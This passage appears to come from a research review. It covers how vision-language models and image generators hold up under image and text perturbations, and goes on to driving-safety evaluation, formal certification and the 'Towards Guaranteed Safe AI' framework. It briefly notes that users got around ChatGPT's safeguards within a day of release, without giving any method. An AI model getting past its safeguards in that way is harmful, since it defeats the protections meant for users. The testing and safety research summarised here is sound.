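Text changes do more harm than image changes in all three tasks. Chen and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones, and the models generally kept more than half of their clean score. Many of the questions can evidently be answered from the wording alone, so damaging the question lowers scores more than damaging the image. The mix of changes also matters, because this set includes deleting a sentence's nouns or verbs, which is harsher than most of the text changes in the earlier benchmark.

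In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) used a program that searches for small changes to the image, the instruction or both that make a model fail, rather than applying fixed severity levels. The models had to draw boxes around named objects in ImageNet photographs and driving scenes.

Qwen3-VL-4B was more sensitive to changes in the text. Kimi-VL failed under all three types of change, often by giving malformed answers. For InternVL3.5-8B and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, the pattern depended on the type of scene and the definition of failure. In several set-ups, changing both inputs caused at least as many failures as changing one, even though each input was altered less. Tests that alter only one input at a time, as the original benchmark does, miss these combinations.

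This study also compared the models with people, which Qiu and colleagues did not do. People located the objects more accurately than the models did on the same altered inputs. But people judged the inputs understandable in only 60% to 76% of assessments, so some of the failures involve inputs that people also found unclear. Because the program looks for failures, its results also give little indication of how often they occur in ordinary use.

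### Zoom blur in newer models

Zoom blur is still one of the most harmful image changes, but not always the worst. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced robustness more than any other image corruption, including when they also corrupted the text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found a different ranking on one of the two tests in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of image change, and left the text alone. The tests were MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects.

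Saxena and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy without any image. They divided the points lost to a corruption by the points gained from having the image:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

A relative corruption error of 100% means the damaged image is no more useful than no image. This measure corrects a weakness of the MMI, which also counts answers that never depended on the image. On MMMU-Pro, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 31.5% with images and 24.4% without them. The worst corruption lowers its score by 7.4 points, which gives an MMI of 23% but a relative corruption error of 104%.

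The next table gives this error for three corruptions at high severity, averaged over nine models.

| Corruption | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 65.6% | 72.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 53.8% | 73.3% |
| Zoom blur | 24.7% | 77.6% |

The original benchmark included elastic distortion but not upsampling, a resampling step that leaves artifacts in the image. On MMBench, elastic distortion does about twice as much harm as zoom blur. Saxena and colleagues set their own severity levels, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. The models' image encoders may also matter. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a separate study of 84 CLIP models found that the encoder's architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur.

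Glass blur, one of the mildest changes in Qiu and colleagues' study, lowered the newer models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points at its lowest setting. It did less damage at the higher settings on both tests. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. They suggest that glass blur and resampling disturb the small patches that the encoders divide an image into. It could also be that the "low" setting actually scrambles the image more than the "high" one.

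Most of the changes had little effect. On MMBench, the reported errors work out to an average loss of 1.7 to 3.5 points per model across all 133 settings. Larger models were not consistently more robust. For example, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL both lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the settings.

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not settle the question, because its benchmark includes only three corruptions, one of which is zoom blur. The benchmark tests image-reading models on 960 questions and also uses three painting styles. GPT-4o had the best overall accuracy but still lost about 16%, and corruptions generally did more harm than painting styles. Bo Li co-authored both this study and the one by Qiu and colleagues.

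These losses are probably larger than a typical user would see, because Xu and colleagues kept only questions that other models had answered correctly with the original image and wrongly with the altered one.

### Typing errors and rewording

The conclusion that character errors do the most harm has the most support, at least among the kinds of text change in the original benchmark. Chen and colleagues found the same. Other kinds of text change can do more harm. In a test of medical models, *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) reports that character errors lowered accuracy on closed-ended questions by 1.84% to 5.35%, while adding unrelated sentences lowered it by 19.97%. Qiu and colleagues did not test anything comparable to the added sentences.

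Commercial models are sensitive to wording too. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-4o changed more than 30% of its answers under each type of text attack (character, word and sentence). Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the fewest. These figures don't show which type of attack is worst, and a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong.

Most of the later evidence on image generators concerns other kinds of change. Xu and colleagues rewrote prompts in Shakespearean style or with rare words and sentence structures. DALL·E 3's performance fell by about 17% overall, and most other generators' fell by more than 25% under at least one style. These prompts were also chosen because other models had failed on them.

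*MetaLogic* (2025) compares pictures generated from prompts that are worded differently but logically equivalent. With DALL·E 3 and Flux.dev, the pictures failed to match in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the logical rule used to reword the prompt. Some of these mismatches may be ordinary variation, since a generator can produce different pictures from the same prompt.

*Imag-Eval* (2026) tests typing errors, but it measures their effect on the lettering inside the generated pictures. Typos in the prompt made the lettering less accurate at most difficulty levels. In 30% of cases, the generators introduced spelling errors other than the ones specified. None of these three studies compares typing errors with rewording on the same newer generator, so the original conclusion about image generation remains untested on newer generators.

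### Tested remedies

Training on altered images can help with some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues report that combining two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave a classifier an effective robustness of 11.2 points on art and other renditions, but they found no consistent benefit across natural shifts. Saxena and colleagues recommend training with resampled and distorted images, but they did not test this.

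Robustness also depends on how a model is adapted to its task. Chen and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with an adapter, a small trainable module inserted into a model whose other parts stay mostly fixed. On VQAv2, CLIP-BART kept 77.6% of its clean score under text damage with a single adapter, which required training only about 4% of the parameters, and 73.7% with full fine-tuning. On GQA, however, the adapter version kept 82.5% under image damage, compared with 89.2% for full fine-tuning. More training data for the task improved clean scores but tended to reduce the percentage of the clean score that models kept under damage.

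Other methods are designed to repair the input or the model's internal representation of it. The method in *Perceive and Calibrate* raised the medical model's accuracy by 2.67% when characters were missing and by 12.73% when the text contained unrelated sentences. *Robust-U1* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs a clean image before answering. The model had the best overall score on R-Bench, a test with realistic image damage, and its lead grew as the damage became more severe.

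*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tests two remedies on GQA: recovering the model's representation of a damaged image, and adapting how the model uses that representation. Averaged over the 15 published combinations of damage and severity, accuracy is 58.9% with neither remedy, the same with recovery alone, 59.6% with adaptation alone, and 59.7% with both. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the scores vary in ways unrelated to severity. For example, without either remedy, accuracy under overexposure is 56.8% at the mildest level and 60.5% at the harshest.

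## How the study relates to the evaluation work of Zhao's lab

The CMU Safe AI Lab's stated mission is to build a "trustworthy AI generalist" for critical applications. Its four research areas are generalizing to unseen environments, making decisions under critical constraints (which it calls AI safety), generative AI for cases with too little data, and uses of AI in transportation and healthcare. According to Zhao's profile at the CMU Robotics Institute, trustworthy AI should also be explainable and verifiable.

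Neither the two pages nor the paper explains how the image-text study fits these aims, so the connection has to be inferred from the work itself. The study is closest to the aim of generalizing, since a model may not have been trained on blurred photographs and misspelled captions. It does not test decisions or constraints, and its scoring deducts the same number of points for a wrong caption whether the mistake is harmless or dangerous.

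Zhao has also co-written work that evaluates AI systems in three other ways, mostly for cars and robots.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed perturbations | a model and a test set altered in preset ways | average scores and relative losses | which changes lower the score, and by how much |
| Accelerated evaluation | a model of the car and a statistical model of traffic | an estimated crash rate | how often the car would crash, if the traffic model is right |
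| Scenario generation | a driving program and a search for situations where it crashes | dangerous scenarios and scores on them | that certain failures exist |
| Certification | a neural network and a limited range of camera positions | a proof that the answer stays the same, if one exists | that no failure exists within that range |

### Accelerated evaluation

Crashes are too rare to measure easily by driving. In the United States in 2013, police-reported crashes happened about once every 530,000 miles and fatal crashes once every 99 million. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used far fewer miles to estimate an automated car's crash rate in one situation, where a human driver changes lanes just in front of it.

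They saw problems with two common alternatives. Fixed test scenarios are repeatable, but manufacturers can tune a car to pass them, and it is unclear how well they represent real traffic. Searching for the worst case exposes weaknesses but ignores how likely that case is. The image-text benchmark is also a fixed test, so developers could tune a model to its perturbations.

Another option is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. If γ is the probability of a crash in one lane change, the number of simulations needed is

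n ≥ (z² / β²) × (1 − γ) / γ

Here β is the acceptable relative error and z depends on the desired confidence. Zhao and colleagues accepted an error of 20% with 80% confidence, which makes z²/β² about 41. Estimating a crash probability of 1 in 100,000 would then take about 4.1 million simulated lane changes.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting the crash rate for the difference. Suppose that one lane change in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the car crashes in 10% of the dangerous ones and never in the others. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary simulations would include about one dangerous lane change and probably no crash. If half of the simulated lane changes are dangerous, there will be about 50 crashes. Dangerous lane changes are then 500 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/500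 of a crash. The 50 crashes count as 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 simulations gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

In general, f(x) is the probability density of situation x in real traffic and f*(x) is its density in the simulation. Each result gets the weight L(x) = f(x) / f*(x), and the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the simulation ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

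Zhao and colleagues found f using data from 403,581 lane changes recorded in a driving study in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They took the cases where the gap between the cars was closing and fitted distributions to the size of the gap and the time left before a collision. They found f* with a program that simulated 500 lane changes, shifted the distribution toward those that had ended in crashes, and repeated the process. The final estimate took 4,020 simulated miles, compared with 47.1 million miles of ordinary driving.

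Importance sampling accounts for only part of such savings. For conflicts, in which the two cars come too close, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of about 16. The reported saving in miles is larger, a factor of 2,770, because the simulation also skips the driving between lane changes.

The estimate can be wrong if the traffic model is wrong or if the search for f* misses an important kind of crash. In the second case, the simulation would rarely produce that kind of crash, and the estimated rate would probably be too low. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Zhao also co-wrote, warns that importance sampling may consistently underestimate risk in complex systems.

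### Why MMI is not a failure rate

The image-text benchmark has nothing that corresponds to f, and its MMI weights all perturbations equally.

The choice of weights can greatly change the average loss. In the tables from Qiu and colleagues, ALBEF's retrieval score on COCO falls by 2.1% when the brightness changes and by 44.1% with zoom blur. With equal weights, the average loss is 23.1%. If, to use invented frequencies, 99% of the altered photographs a service receives differed in brightness and 1% had zoom blur, the average loss would be about 2.5%. For a camera mounted on a fast vehicle, zoom blur might be much more common and the loss much larger.

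Even with the right weights, the result would be a loss of score, not a failure rate, because the retrieval score is the sum of six different recall percentages. A failure rate needs a definition of failure, such as ranking a wrong caption first. By that definition, zero-shot CLIP fails on 14.8% of the Flickr30K photographs with changed brightness and 37.7% of those with zoom blur. The same invented frequencies give an overall failure rate of 15.0%. A company could do this calculation with the published scores if it knew how often its users' photographs had each kind of damage and how severe it was.

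### Dangerous driving scenarios

SafeBench tests self-driving programs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Bo Li co-wrote both SafeBench and the image-text study. Xu, Ding and colleagues started with eight types of pre-crash situation from the US road-safety agency, such as another vehicle running a red light, and used four algorithms to generate versions of each. Two algorithms search for positions or movements of other road users that make the car crash. The other two add rules or constraints, because an unrestricted search can produce scenarios that break traffic rules or physical laws.

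The algorithms generated 3,140 scenarios. The researchers kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four driving programs crashed the car, then scored the programs on ten measures, including collisions, route completion and smoothness. The table shows the overall scores, where higher is better.

| Driving program | Ordinary scenarios | Dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
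| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |

Xu, Ding and colleagues see a trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving, because SAC does best on the ordinary scenarios and worst on the dangerous ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four programs. PPO does best on the dangerous scenarios and almost as well as SAC on the ordinary ones, while DDPG does poorly on both.

The drops are also larger partly because the researchers chose scenarios in which these same four programs had crashed. For one of the generation algorithms, this selection raised the collision rate from 49% to 79%. SafeBench also doesn't record how likely each scenario is in real traffic, so nobody can convert its collision rates into crash rates on the road. The image-text benchmark avoids the selection problem because it applies the same perturbations whether or not a model fails on them.

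One test in SafeBench compares two vehicle detectors. SECOND uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and CLOCs combines lidar with camera images. On objects of moderate difficulty, adversarial changes to the scene reduced average precision from 86.8% to 59.8% for SECOND and from 76.5% to 62.0% for CLOCs. The researchers suggest that the two inputs complement each other. That helps when both inputs show the same object, but in image-text retrieval the caption used as the search query is the only record of what the user wants, so a clear photograph can't make up for a misspelled query.

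Zhao's later publications continue the work on driving and also connect language models with robots. The dblp page *Ding Zhao* lists DiffScene (2025), which uses a diffusion model to generate dangerous driving scenarios, and a 2024 paper with Jielin Qiu on robots that act on written summaries of a scene.

### Certified robustness to camera motion

A driving program may pass every scenario it is tested on and still fail in an untested one. Certification aims to prove that no failure exists within a defined range of inputs. Zhao co-wrote two papers, published in 2022 and 2024, on certifying vision models against camera movement using a technique called smoothing. A smoothed model classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, it provably holds, with high confidence, for every alteration up to a certain size.

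Other methods analyze the network directly. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) explains that a program can pass a whole set of inputs through a network and calculate a region that contains every possible output. If the same label has the highest score throughout that region, the network gives that label to every input in the set.

Zhao and four colleagues proposed MetaRoom, a test for programs that verify neural networks, which is part of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Its images come from detailed 3D scans of indoor scenes. A network assigns one of 20 labels to an object, and the program has to prove that the label stays correct while the camera shifts along one axis or turns around another.

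A proof for MetaRoom covers every camera position in its range, but that range is far smaller than the movements a robot makes. It can be as small as a hundredth of a millimeter or 0.00025 degrees. If a camera moves a hundredth of a millimeter toward an object one meter away, the object grows by about 0.001% in the picture, while even the mildest zoom blur in the image-text benchmark enlarges the picture by up to 11%. The networks have only four or six layers, and the images measure 32 by 56 pixels.

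Certifying larger movements is still difficult. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) calls robustness to camera motion an open problem. It presents a method for calculating how pixel values depend on the camera's position and uses the method to find weaknesses in a model that recognizes runways.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Zhao is also one of 17 authors of a position paper that argues for guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. He is listed as a contributing author, not among the lead or core authors. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safety-critical system should have three parts besides the AI itself:

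- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the behavior of other road users, and the specification would be a set of driving rules. The 2016 lane-change study has simple versions of all three parts. Its traffic model is a world model, its specification is that the car should not crash, and importance sampling estimates how often the car breaks that specification.

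Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for critical systems, because it can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in use. If an automated car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably low under the same conditions, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume such distribution shifts will happen.

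"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standardized set of tests is level 2, and an automated search for inputs that fool the system is level 4. Level 8 is its minimum for a strong guarantee, and level 9 is a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. By these definitions, the image-text benchmark is at level 2 and SafeBench's search for crashes is close to level 4. A MetaRoom proof would reach level 9, but only for one image and a tiny camera movement.

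### What a perturbation benchmark could add

A perturbation benchmark could still help build such a system. Its results show which conditions a world model needs to include. If a robot's vision model fails on images with zoom blur, for example, the world model has to cover fast movement toward objects. Researchers could also use the altered images to test a monitor that detects unsuitable inputs and switches the robot to a backup system.

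Another use is to test whether backup detectors fail independently. If two detectors each fail at most once in n cases and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Running the same blurred images through both would show whether they tend to fail together, which would make the real risk higher.

The perturbations could also serve as small specifications. The benchmark's example caption about a strainer full of apples has 41 letters, so there are 1,025 ways to replace one letter with another. A program could try them all and check whether any changes the top search result. The guarantee would be complete, but only for that caption, that collection of photographs and that type of error.

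Average scores at five severity levels guarantee nothing about inputs outside the test. The benchmark also measures only whether an answer is right, not its consequences. A mislabeled object is a nuisance in a photo search but could cause an injury if a robot acts on the label. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a world model and a definition of harm, which the benchmark does not provide.

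### Can the world model be accurate enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that the real world is too messy for strong guarantees. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Agustín Martínez Suñé, responding to a critic, also points out that the framework does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small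 probability of harm.

These replies answer the charge that the framework promises certainty, but they do not show that useful guarantees are achievable. With an error probability ε of 1 in 1,000 per step, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps. At 1 in 10,000, it guarantees 90%. Someone also has to show that ε is that small in the conditions where the system will work. For a system that relies on cameras, much of that evidence would have to come from tests on real and altered images.
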